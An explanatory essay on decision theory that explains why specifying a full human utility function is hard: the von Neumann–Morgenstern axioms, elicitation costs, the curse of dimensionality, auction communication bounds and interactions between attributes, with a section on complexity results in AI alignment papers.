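# Why a full human utility function is hard to specify: the curse of dimensionality and interaction effects

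## Utility functions, attributes and what a full specification would be

In decision theory, the study of which choices are reasonable given a person's beliefs and desires, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the person prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. Economists and philosophers often assume that a person has such a function, but writing one out is hard. People care about many things at once, and each additional thing multiplies the number of combinations that need a utility, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. The worth of one good also often depends on which others come with it, so a combination can't always be valued by valuing its parts separately.

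How serious these obstacles are depends on what a utility function has to contain, and that goes back to preferences.

### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from a single relation, "at least as preferable as", and uses it to define strict preference and indifference. Someone who finds tea at least as preferable as coffee, but not the other way round, strictly prefers tea. Someone who finds each at least as preferable as the other is indifferent between them.

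This relation puts a set of options in order if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose a person holds A, would swap it for B, and would swap B for C, yet strictly prefers A to C. That person should be willing to give up C plus a small sum to get A back. They would then hold A again but have less money, and the same trades could be repeated.

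For a finite set of options, numbers can represent preferences, with the preferred option always getting the higher number, if and only if the preference ordering is complete and transitive. These numbers form an ordinal utility function, in which only their order matters. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe these preferences correctly, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

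Many economists once thought that utility could only rank options. Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists had no accurate way to measure pleasure and should keep to ordinal comparisons, and in the 1930s Hicks and Allen wanted to abandon any stronger notion of utility altogether, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences.

Ordinal utilities can't tell us which of two gambles is better, because comparing their averages gives an answer that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose one coin toss is between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, for an average of 3, and another is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. The first toss looks better. If we change the 5 to a 10, the four outcomes keep the same order, so the new numbers are just as correct, but the second toss now averages 5 and looks better.

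### The standard gamble and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

What the ordinal numbers lack is any measure of the distance between outcomes. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, saw that a person's attitude to lotteries could supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with three holidays. Somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and then ask one question: what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would make a lottery exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok? If the answer is three quarters, then the utility of Bangkok is

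(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4.

If the person had been content with a very small chance of Cardiff, they would evidently consider Bangkok not much better than Amsterdam. Decision analysts call this question a standard gamble. It is a basic tool of elicitation, which means finding out a person's preferences by asking questions or offering choices. The questioner may have to try several probabilities before finding the one at which the person is indifferent.

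The resulting numbers are cardinal, meaning they measure the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as the order of the outcomes. As with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the zero and the size of a unit are conventions and everything else is fixed. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok has to be 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. One person's numbers cannot be compared with another's, however, so a "human utility function" always belongs to a particular person. Two travellers might give identical answers even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

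There is something suspicious about the method so far. It assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities, and that looks like the very thing in need of support. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem replaces the assumption with four conditions on preferences themselves:

- Completeness, as above, but now covering lotteries as well as certain outcomes.
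- Transitivity, likewise.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B as a prize in a lottery, and leaving the rest of the lottery alone, never makes the lottery worse.

These conditions come with a technical assumption that only the final chance of each prize matters, not the number of stages in the lottery. By the theorem, a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function exists for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

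The reasoning behind it amounts to a standard gamble for every outcome. Give the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. Continuity guarantees that each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between best and worst; let the chance of the best in that gamble be the outcome's utility, u. Now take any lottery, with outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on at probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃. Independence allows a swap of each prize for its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. After all the swaps only the best and the worst outcomes remain as prizes, and the total chance of the best is

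p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Since a larger chance of the best outcome is always preferable, the person ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

The continuity condition implies that a person would accept some nonzero probability of death, however tiny, to gain $10. Many people deny this about themselves, yet would take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill. The independence condition concerns alternative prizes, of which the person will get only one. The theorem leaves open whether a car and a rail pass are worth more or less together than apart.

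### Real preferences, and a generous assumption

People break these conditions. The best-known case is the paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. It can be shown with two choices, each settled by drawing one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets, the other pays $2,500 on 33, and the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 option. But the second choice is the first with the $2,400 on those 66 tickets removed from both options. Independence requires the same pick both times, so no utility function over sums of money fits both answers.

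Completeness is open to doubt in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If "preference" means only what a person would choose, completeness holds automatically, because they will end up choosing something. If it means a judgment about which option is better, completeness can fail, because a person may have no such judgment. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for people who lack some of these judgments.

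Experiments also find gaps in people's preferences. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) offered people gambles for money and paid them according to preferences estimated from their choices, rather than the choices themselves. They found that 39% of subjects expressed incomplete preferences, as distinct from indifference. Incompleteness was about as common when the odds were objectively known, so the likely cause is imprecise tastes rather than vague beliefs about the odds. Money gambles should be an easy case, since nearly everyone wants more money, so people's preferences between careers or places to live are probably no sharper.

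When people can put off a decision, they seem to depart from utility maximisation more by hesitating than by contradicting themselves. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that deferral was the main departure for most subjects who deferred choices, and that a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explains most of these subjects better than the standard model. People also choose inconsistently, but less so with practice. In the experiment of *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the share of subjects who violated transitivity at least once fell from 25% to 12% with repetition, and by the last round subjects were deciding more than twice as fast as in the first. They may still have been discovering their preferences, or constructing them, while the researchers measured them. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both incompleteness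 and intransitivity in its data, and notes that nobody has yet put a model allowing for both into the form of the standard theories of risk.

So a real person may well have no utility function in the strict sense. People can still choose sensibly with incomplete preferences, but to see how hard a utility function would be to write down, we can assume that one exists. The assumption is not absurd, since most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, hold that a rational person's incomplete preferences should at least be "coherently extendible", meaning that one could fill in the gaps without breaking transitivity or the other requirements. Suppose someone has filled them in, and the resulting preferences satisfy every condition of the theorem. The theorem then guarantees that this person has a utility function, but does not specify it. If the function is too big to write out even in this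 case, the difficulty does not come from muddled preferences.

### Outcomes, attributes and specifications

An outcome here is a complete description of how things turn out in every respect a person cares about, and each of those respects is an attribute. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of someone looking for a flat who cares only about size, location and cost. For this person, "40 square metres, central, £500 a month" is a full outcome. They are indifferent between two flats that agree on all three attributes, even if one has blue doors and the other green.

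Nobody is really like that. The attributes of an actual life would include the person's own happiness, their social standing, how their relatives are doing and their moral concerns. If it matters to someone whether they told a lie to get the flat, then getting it honestly and getting it by lying are different outcomes. Redescribing outcomes in this way can also resolve the Allais paradox. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than just winning nothing, because of the regret, and if the outcome includes that regret, the popular pair of choices is consistent. Critics worry that such redescriptions could make almost any behaviour count as consistent, which would leave the theory with no content. Each redescription also adds an attribute, which makes the utility function harder to specify in practice.

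Choosing the attributes takes some care. In the textbook's example, the flat-hunter scores a small central flat at +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, and a larger suburban one at −2, +3 and −1. The totals are −2 and 0, so the suburban flat wins. Then the flat-hunter adds two more attributes, "short commute" and "can get up later", each worth +1 for the central flat and −1 for the suburban one. Now the central flat wins by 0 to −2, even though neither flat has changed, because the new attributes count the benefits of a good location again.

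A full specification fixes the utility of every possible outcome, either as a list with one number per outcome or as a formula for calculating those numbers. A partial specification fixes some preferences, or puts limits on some utilities, and leaves the rest open. "Cardiff is better than Amsterdam" is a partial specification, and so is nearly everything people say about what they want.

### A world with eight outcomes

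For a case small enough to write out completely, take a person who cares about three yes-or-no attributes of their home life. The home is either a country house or a city flat, they have a car or not, and they have a rail pass or not. That makes eight outcomes, with these utilities:

| | Neither | Car only | Rail pass only | Car and rail pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City flat | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6.5 |
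| Country house | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8.5 |

The worst outcome is the country house with no transport, at 0, and the best is the same house with both a car and a rail pass, at 8.5. Those two numbers set the scale, and a standard gamble could be used to find each of the other six. For example, the city flat with a rail pass scores 6 because this person would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 6/8.5 (about 71%) chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst.

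"Every outcome with a car scores at least 4" is true of this person, but it is only a partial specification because it doesn't determine whether they would rather live in the city or the country. The eight numbers are a full specification, which determines the person's preferences among the eight outcomes and among all gambles over them. For example, the person would choose the city flat with a rail pass over a coin toss between the country house with a car and the country house with neither a car nor a rail pass, because the flat scores 6 and the toss averages (8 + 0)/2 = 4.

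## How the cost of specification grows with the number of attributes

The table for the person choosing a home has eight entries, which a questioner could fill in within a few minutes. If the person also cares about having a garden, the table needs sixteen entries, and a fifth yes-or-no attribute takes it to thirty-two. A table of this size is still manageable, but each new attribute doubles the number of entries, so filling it in soon becomes impractical.

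### Bellman's phrase

The term "curse of dimensionality" comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, a method for planning sequences of decisions, in the 1950s. The preface to his 1957 book on the method, which MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books* reproduces in part, describes the state of a system as a list of components, such as position and momentum, or stockpiles and production capacities. At each stage the planner chooses how to change the system. Bellman's method calculates how good each possible state is, so the planner only has to look one step ahead.

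That makes long sequences manageable, but it doesn't help with the number of components. If each component can take 100 values, a system with one component has 100 states, one with three has a million, and one with six has a trillion. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) quotes the preface to a 1956 technical report, where Bellman warned that problems with many variables are far from routine to solve and called the difficulties "the curse of dimensionality". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension* traces the term to the 1957 book and uses it for any problem in which even the best method takes exponentially more work as the number of dimensions grows.

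### The argument applied to utility functions

The case against writing out a full utility function has four premises:

1. Many attributes matter to people.
2. Outcomes multiply. With n attributes at m levels each, there are mⁿ outcomes.
3. Nobody can infer the utility of one outcome from the utilities of the others.
4. Each utility therefore has to come from a human answer, and human answers are scarce.

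If all four are true, a full specification takes about mⁿ answers.

A modest description of a job or a place to live might have ten attributes with five levels each, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible outcomes. At ten seconds per answer, which is optimistic for a standard gamble, asking one question per outcome would take about three years without breaks. An eleventh attribute would raise the total to about fifteen years, and a twelfth to about seventy-seven.

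Using coarser attributes only delays the problem. Even thirty yes-or-no attributes give 2³⁰ outcomes, or 1,073,741,824. The home-life example reaches thirty attributes if the person cares about which of the eight situations they are in during each of the next ten years, with three attributes for each year. Asking one question about each outcome, at ten seconds per question, would take about 340 years.

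Watching what people do instead of asking them wouldn't supply enough data either. Someone who made one informative choice every ten seconds, sixteen hours a day for eighty years, would make about 168 million choices, less than a sixth of the number of outcomes.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, as a simpler task shows. Suppose the questioner only wants to know which outcomes the person would find acceptable, not their utilities. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ outcomes and, as Ellis points out, 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways of labelling each one acceptable or not. That is 256 ways for three attributes and over four billion for five. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of labellings that remain possible. So if every labelling is possible at the start, finding the right one can take 2ⁿ answers, one per outcome, however well the questions are chosen. To do better,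 the questioner must be able to rule out some labellings before asking anything.

### Asking

The economist Steve Keen, author of *Debunking Economics* (2001), has used the same arithmetic against the textbook theory of the consumer. According to the summary in Economics Network's *Utility, Substitution and Demand*, Keen argues that the number of comparisons a shopper must make grows exponentially with the number of goods on sale, so shoppers can't plausibly choose by forming preferences between all the options. Even a shopper who only decides whether to buy each of thirty goods has over a billion possible baskets, and a supermarket stocks far more than thirty goods. Keen concludes that people choose from a tiny subset of the options, and that what matters is how habit, advertising and the like narrow the options down.

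The Economics Network tutorial accepts that this rules out utility maximisation as an account of what consumers consciously do. But it says economists treat the consumer as a black box and use utility functions to describe behaviour approximately. Habits and the layout of shops might explain how people behave as if they had ranked everything. Whether they do behave that way is an empirical question, and the tutorial acknowledges that people often depart from the predictions of simple models.

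This reply may satisfy an economist who wants to predict demand, but it is less useful to someone who wants to write the function down, because a description of choices among a billion baskets still needs a billion entries unless the choices follow some pattern. Keen's point also makes shoppers' answers less trustworthy. If shoppers never consider most baskets, they may make up an opinion on the spot when asked about one of them.

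Decision-analysis software gives some idea of how large a table people can fill in. In the program DEXi, users build a model for evaluating options by filling in tables with a rule for every combination of attribute levels. DEXi's help page *Combinatorial Explosion* describes tables of up to 25 rules as usually quite easy to define and tables of about 100 as quite difficult. Above 500, it calls the task "extremely hard if not impossible". The program warns users at 200 rules and does not allow more than 1,000.

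Attributes with five levels reach these limits quickly. Two attributes need 25 rules, three need 125, four need 625, and five need 3,125, which is over the program's maximum. The ten-attribute example needs nearly ten thousand times that maximum. The help page bases its advice on experience, not on an experiment, but the exact limits hardly matter when the gap is this wide. It also says that the number of attributes is itself a burden, since most people find it hard to combine four attributes even when the table is small.

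DEXi reduces the number of rules by arranging the attributes in a tree, with no more than three combined in any one judgment. A single table for nine five-level attributes would need 1,953,125 rules. If the user instead sorts the attributes into three groups of three, grades each group on a five-level scale, and then combines the three grades, four tables of 125 rules are enough, or 500 rules in all.

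The saving is enormous, but it assumes that the attributes in a group matter only through the group's grade. The home-life example violates this assumption. The car and the rail pass would naturally form a group called "transport", with each combination graded from poor to excellent. In the city this person prefers the rail pass alone (6) to the car alone (4), but in the country they prefer the car alone (8) to the rail pass alone (1), so no single ranking of transport fits both homes. The person could give each of the four combinations its own unranked grade, but then the table for the home would be as large as before.

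### Learning from samples

A questioner could ask about a sample of outcomes and estimate the rest by assuming that similar outcomes have similar utilities. This assumption gives up some of the third premise, and statistical learning methods often rely on assumptions like it. But when there are many attributes, few outcomes are similar to each other.

If every attribute is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and outcomes are spread evenly, then with one attribute, the 1% of outcomes closest to a given outcome cover 1% of the scale. With ten attributes, a box that contains 1% of the outcomes has to cover 63% of the scale in every attribute, because 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. Outcomes that far apart may have little in common. MLweb's *The curse of dimensionality* gives the related example of looking for a function's lowest point by sampling, which it says is already intractable in as few as five or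 six dimensions.

Statisticians have a formula for how fast the error falls as the sample grows. Let N be the number of samples, d the number of dimensions (here, attributes), and s the smoothness of the function, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay within fixed limits. With s = 1, utility can't change faster than a certain rate as the attributes vary. The questioner estimates the utility of an outcome from noisy answers about sampled outcomes within some distance h of it, and there are two sources of error:

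- About N × h^d of the samples are that close, so the noise that survives averaging adds a squared error of about 1/(N × h^d).
- The neighbours have slightly different utilities from the target. With a suitable method of interpolation, this adds a squared error of about h^(2s).

A smaller h reduces the second error but increases the first, because fewer samples are close enough to use. The best compromise makes the two equal, which happens at h = N^(−1/(2s+d)). The squared error is then about

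N^(−2s/(2s+d)).

It is a standard result that no other method achieves a faster rate across all functions of the given smoothness. For a squared error of 0.01, which means a typical error of a tenth of the scale, and with constants ignored, the number of samples comes to 10^(2 + d/s):

| Attributes (d) | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 320 | about 160 |
| 5 | 10 million | about 32,000 | 1,000 |
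| 10 | 1 trillion | 10 million | 10,000 |

With s = 1, each additional attribute multiplies the number of samples by ten. A trillion answers at ten seconds each would take more than 300,000 years. The trillion answers exceed the 9,765,625 outcomes counted earlier because the attributes now vary continuously and each answer contains some noise. The exact numbers are unreliable, since the constants left out of such formulas can depend on d.

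The problem would remain even if every answer were exact. For a function of d variables with k bounded derivatives, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives an error of order n^(−k/d) from n exact measurements. This rate is for estimating the function's average value, but the encyclopedia adds that many of the results are similar for approximating the function itself. With k = 1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes on the order of 10^d measurements, or ten billion for ten attributes.

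Smoothness reduces the number of answers needed. In the last column of the table, ten attributes need only ten thousand answers, which a person could give in about twenty-eight hours. But smoothness has to rise in proportion to the number of attributes to keep the number of answers down, and there is no obvious reason why human utilities should be that smooth. For example, a person who arrives at the station one minute after the last train has left is much worse off than one who arrives a minute before it leaves.

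### Communicating

Suppose a person knows their own utilities exactly and only has to communicate enough of them for someone else to make a good decision. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that this is in general just as hard as communicating all of them, even though most outcomes will never be serious candidates.

A combinatorial auction sells several items at once to bidders who may value an item differently depending on what else they win. A well-known example is the sale of radio spectrum licences in the United States. Each item works like a yes-or-no attribute and each bundle of items like an outcome, so with L items there are 2^L − 1 bundles to value, leaving out the empty one. With thirty items, a bidder would have to report over a billion numbers to value every bundle. Auction designers had hoped to avoid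 this by asking bidders about a few bundles at a time.

Nisan and Segal show that any procedure that always finds the most valuable division of the items must, in the worst case, transmit at least 2^L − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to describe one bidder's complete valuation. This bound holds even though the model assumes that every bidder follows the procedure faithfully.

The proof pairs every valuation with a mirror image. If a bidder values each bundle S at v(S), the mirror-image bidder values S at v(all the items) − v(all the items except S). When these two bidders divide the items, every division has the same total value. Suppose another valuation, w, led to the same messages when paired with its own mirror image. Bidders know only their own values, so the same messages would also be acceptable to a bidder with valuation v paired with w's mirror image, and to a bidder with valuation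 w paired with v's. All four pairs would end with the same division. Algebra shows that this division can be the best one for both mixed pairs only if v and w agree on every bundle. Different valuations therefore need different messages, so the messages have to convey the whole valuation.

In the simplest textbook economies, one price per good is enough to coordinate everyone. Friedrich Hayek argued that prices summarise more knowledge than anyone could send to a central planner. Here, however, the procedure has to find a price for every bundle of goods.

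Accepting a rough answer doesn't help much either. With two bidders, selling everything as a single lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the maximum total value. With thirty items, guaranteeing more than half requires at least 155 million bits (the number of ways to choose fifteen items from thirty). A computer could send that in seconds, but a person who gave one yes-or-no answer every ten seconds would need 49 years. For some probability distributions over valuations, even beating the single-lot sale on average takes an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

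The theorem doesn't apply directly to a person choosing alone, because they have nobody to inform. It fits delegation better. If someone sends an agent to buy the best combination of features, and the seller can charge any price for each combination, the seller acts as the second bidder.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

Two recent papers make similar arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is likely, and they exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected values for each objective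 differ by at most a small amount ε.

Nayebi proves that the agents can always reach agreement within a number of messages on the order of MN²D, plus a term that doesn't depend on D. This bound is linear in the number of states, D, but D is often exponential in the length of the input, as Nayebi notes in the first version of the paper (Nayebi, 2025). If a state is a combination of n yes-or-no attributes, D is 2ⁿ, so for one person, one machine, one objective and thirty attributes, MN²D is over four billion. This result assumes that the agents are perfectly rational and honest, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise. For agents with limited computing power who have to learn by sampling, the time within which agreement is guaranteed is exponential in D itself.

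Nayebi's theorems support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. MN²D is an upper bound, so the agents might finish sooner. A lower bound that also grows with D applies only to a restricted class of conversations, in which no single bit can shift the probabilities by more than a fixed factor and the agents first reconcile their beliefs in a particular way. The lower bound for all conversations is of order MN² log(1/ε) bits and does not depend on D. Ignoring constants, that is fewer than 3,000 bits for one person, one machine and a hundred objectives, with agreement to within 0.01. This bound grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for instance if every state needs its own objective.

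The D in the upper bound comes from the work of aligning the agents' beliefs about the world, rather than their values. Agents who begin with the same beliefs don't need to do this work.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict their judgments, and further training steers the language model towards outputs with high predicted scores. The paper proposes a trilemma, according to which no such system can have all three of these properties:

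- Representativeness: the system's estimate of how much people value its behaviour is within ε of the true average across a large and diverse population.
- Tractability: the amounts of data and computation grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.
- Robustness: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average value stays above a set minimum when conditions change or someone tampers with the system.

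Sahoo and colleagues estimate that when ε is below 0.01 and δ is below 0.001, the computation requires at least 2^d operations, multiplied by other factors, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. They expect serious difficulty beyond about fifty dimensions and a million people. Fifty dimensions give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, contexts.

This is weaker evidence than the auction theorem. The paper states the bound without a full proof and acknowledges that its "complexity sketches" rely on worst-case reasoning, which may overstate the complexity in particular settings. The formula also oddly divides by n, which the paper elsewhere uses for population size, so the bound shrinks as the population grows, even though large populations are supposed to be part of the difficulty. The exponential part comes from counting contexts, as the earlier argument counted outcomes, and it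 assumes that good behaviour in one context is little evidence of good behaviour in the next.

### Worst cases and structure

In all of these cases, the specification grows exponentially because the function could be almost anything. The size of a table is a poor guide to the length of the shortest instructions for filling it in, because the entries may follow a rule. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers has about 10²⁰ entries, yet children learn a method that produces any of them.

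According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the curse of dimensionality typically appears in the worst case, and whether a problem suffers from it depends on exactly which functions are allowed. For example, minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) function does not suffer from it. Some problems also become tractable when certain variables matter much more than others, which is common in practice and probably true of human preferences.

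Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee and sample outcomes at random. The error in an average estimated from n random samples shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) whatever the number of dimensions, so about ten thousand random outcomes would be enough to estimate the average utility of all 9,765,625 to within roughly 0.01. But the average doesn't show which outcomes are good. Random sampling can do more in some settings. *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Rust, 1997) proves that it defeats the curse for one class of the sequential decision problems that Bellman studied. But according to the Encyclopedia, many other intractable problems stay intractable under random sampling.

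Nisan and Segal say that an auction can avoid enormous communication only if the bidders' preferences are known in advance to belong to some restricted class. If the items are substitutes in a certain strict sense, one price per item is enough, so thirty items need thirty prices instead of a billion. If we know only that each item adds less value the more items a bidder already has, finding the best division still takes an exponential amount of communication. But the auctioneer can guarantee at least half the maximum value by going through the items in order and giving each to whoever would gain most from it at that point. With ten bidders and thirty items, this takes 300 numbers, whereas selling everything as one lot guarantees only a tenth of the maximum.

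The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the fourth matters only if the third is true. The number of questions needed for a full specification therefore depends on how well a person's utilities for some outcomes predict their utilities for the rest. If each of ten five-level attributes contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, fifty numbers would determine all 9,765,625 utilities. If a few underlying concerns explained most of what a person wants, even fewer numbers might approximate them. If the utilities followed no pattern at all, the questioner would again need to ask questions around the clock for three years.

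## Interactions between goods and the conditions that exclude them

For the person choosing a home, how much an attribute adds to utility depends on the other attributes. A car raises the utility of the city flat from 3 to 4 but that of the country house from 0 to 8, so we can't assign the car a single value and reuse it.

### Measuring an interaction

An interaction is the amount by which the value of one attribute changes with the level of another. It is a difference between two differences. Without a rail pass, a car adds 8 in the country and 1 in the city, so the interaction between the car and the country house is

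(8 − 0) − (4 − 3) = 7.

The answer is the same from the other direction. Moving from the city to the country costs this person 3 if they have no car and gains them 4 if they have one, and 4 − (−3) is also 7. For any two yes-or-no attributes, with everything else held fixed,

interaction = u(both) − u(first only) − u(second only) + u(neither).

Two goods are complements if their interaction is positive, meaning that together they add more utility than the sum of what each adds alone. They are substitutes if their interaction is negative. The car and the country house are strong complements, while the car and the rail pass are mild substitutes. In the city, the car alone adds 1 and the pass alone adds 3, but together they add only 3.5, an interaction of −0.5. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, gives the example of a fruit basket in which each extra apple adds less the more bananas there are.

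A single good can have diminishing returns without interacting with any other good. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, points out that the money needed to compensate a person for losing some air depends on how much air they have, and uses this as an objection to formulas that give each attribute a constant weight. But a curved function for air, steep when air is scarce and flat when it is plentiful, would account for this without any interaction. Air and money interact only if the same extra air adds a different amount of utility when the person is rich than when they are poor.

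Interactions can also involve more than two attributes. A three-way interaction is how much a two-way interaction changes when a third attribute changes. In the home-life example it is zero, because the car and the pass interact by −0.5 in both the country (8.5 − 8 − 1 + 0) and the city. Suppose the country station opened a car park, making it practical to drive there and take the train, and the value of the country house with both a car and a pass rose from 8.5 to 10. The car and the pass would then be complements in the country (+1) but still substitutes in the city (−0.5), so the three-way interaction would be 1.5. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) extends this definition to any number of attributes.

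These pieces are enough to rebuild the whole table, starting from the city flat with no car and no rail pass:

| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| City flat with neither (the baseline) | 3 |
| Country house | −3 |
| Car | +1 |
| Rail pass | +3 |
| Country house and car | +7 |
| Country house and rail pass | −2 |
| Car and rail pass | −0.5 |
| All three | 0 |

The utility of an outcome is the sum of the values in the rows that apply to it. For example, the country house with both a car and a pass has a utility of 3 − 3 + 1 + 3 + 7 − 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 8.5.

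The largest number in the table is an interaction. The country house with both a car and a pass is the best of the eight outcomes, but someone who knew only the baseline and the three single effects would expect it to score 4 and the city flat with both to be best, at 7. The single effects also depend on the baseline. If the baseline were the country house with neither, the car's effect would be +8 instead of +1, and the pass's would be +1 instead of +3.

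Using eight terms to describe eight outcomes saves no work, so the decomposition helps only if we know in advance that many of the terms are zero. Thirty yes-or-no attributes have 30 single effects, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and the full list, up to the term for all thirty at once, is as long as the table of outcomes. If nothing beyond pairs matters, 466 numbers are enough, including the baseline. At ten seconds per number, specifying them takes less than an hour and a half. Adding the triples brings the total to 4,526 numbers and more than twelve hours.

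### Interactions that depend on the scale

Some interactions come from the choice of numbers, not from the preferences. If a person's utility is x × y, where x and y can each be 1 or 10, the four outcomes score 1, 10, 10 and 100, so the interaction is 100 − 10 − 10 + 1 = 81. Taking base-10 logarithms changes the scores to 0, 1, 1 and 2. The outcomes keep their order, but the interaction is now zero, because log(xy) = log x + log y. For medical decisions, Abbas uses a value function of this kind, xy^η, where x is consumption in dollars, y is health on a scale from 0 (instant painless death) to 1 (no disability), and η sets the trade-off between them. Its logarithm is log x + η log y, which is additive as long as neither x nor y is zero.

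The utility functions xy and log(xy) rank certain outcomes the same way, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose one coin toss gives (1, 1) or (10, 10), and another gives (1, 10) or (10, 1). For a person whose utility is xy, the first toss is far better, because it averages 50.5 and the second averages 10. A person whose utility is log(xy) is indifferent, because both tosses average 1 (using base 10). We could therefore tell these two people apart with a few standard gambles.

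A rescaling that keeps the outcomes in order cannot remove a reversal of preference. For example, the home-chooser prefers the rail pass to the car in the city (6 to 4) but the car to the rail pass in the country (8 to 1), and any such rescaling preserves both preferences. An additive function cannot represent both, because the home would add the same amount to the value of either form of transport. Whichever was preferred in the city would therefore have to be preferred in the country too.

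In Weirich's simple example of a reversal, whether a left or a right glove is better to have depends on which glove the person already has. Other reversals are harder to notice. Grabisch and Labreuche describe an evaluation of students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages. Among students with 40 in mathematics, one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages ranks above one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages, because a student who is weak in one science needs to be good at the other. Among students with 80 in mathematics, the order is the opposite. A higher mark in any subject is better whatever the other marks are, so examining one subject at a time would not reveal the reversal.

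### Three kinds of independence

Decision analysts use several conditions to exclude interactions. In order of increasing strength, they are:

- Preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the person's ranking of outcomes that differ only within the group doesn't depend on the levels at which the rest are fixed.
- Utility independence. This is the same condition applied to gambles. The person's ranking of gambles over the group doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the rest.
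- Additive independence. The attributes are additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute, taken by itself, the same chances of each level.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced utility independence as a more general basis for utility functions than the additive form. It implies preferential independence because a certain outcome is just a gamble with one possible result, as Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, notes. The converse fails, and the home-life example shows why. Treat the home and the car as a group, and see whether preferences over the group depend on the rail pass:

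| | Country, no car | City, no car | City, car | Country, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a pass | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| With a pass | 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

The order is the same in both rows, so the group is preferentially independent of the pass. Suppose the person can choose between the city flat without a car and a coin toss that gives them the country house either with or without a car. Without a rail pass, the toss is better, with an average utility of 4 against 3 for the flat. With a pass, the flat is better, at 6 against an average of 4.75 for the toss. The pass changes which gamble they prefer without changing how they rank outcomes that are certain, so the group is not utility independent of the pass.

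Abbas describes a hypothetical cancer patient whose preferences follow a similar pattern. The patient always wants more money and a better quality of life. At the highest quality of life, they are neutral about financial risk, so they value a coin toss between nothing and $1 million the same as a certain $500,000. At any lower quality of life, they prefer the certain $500,000.

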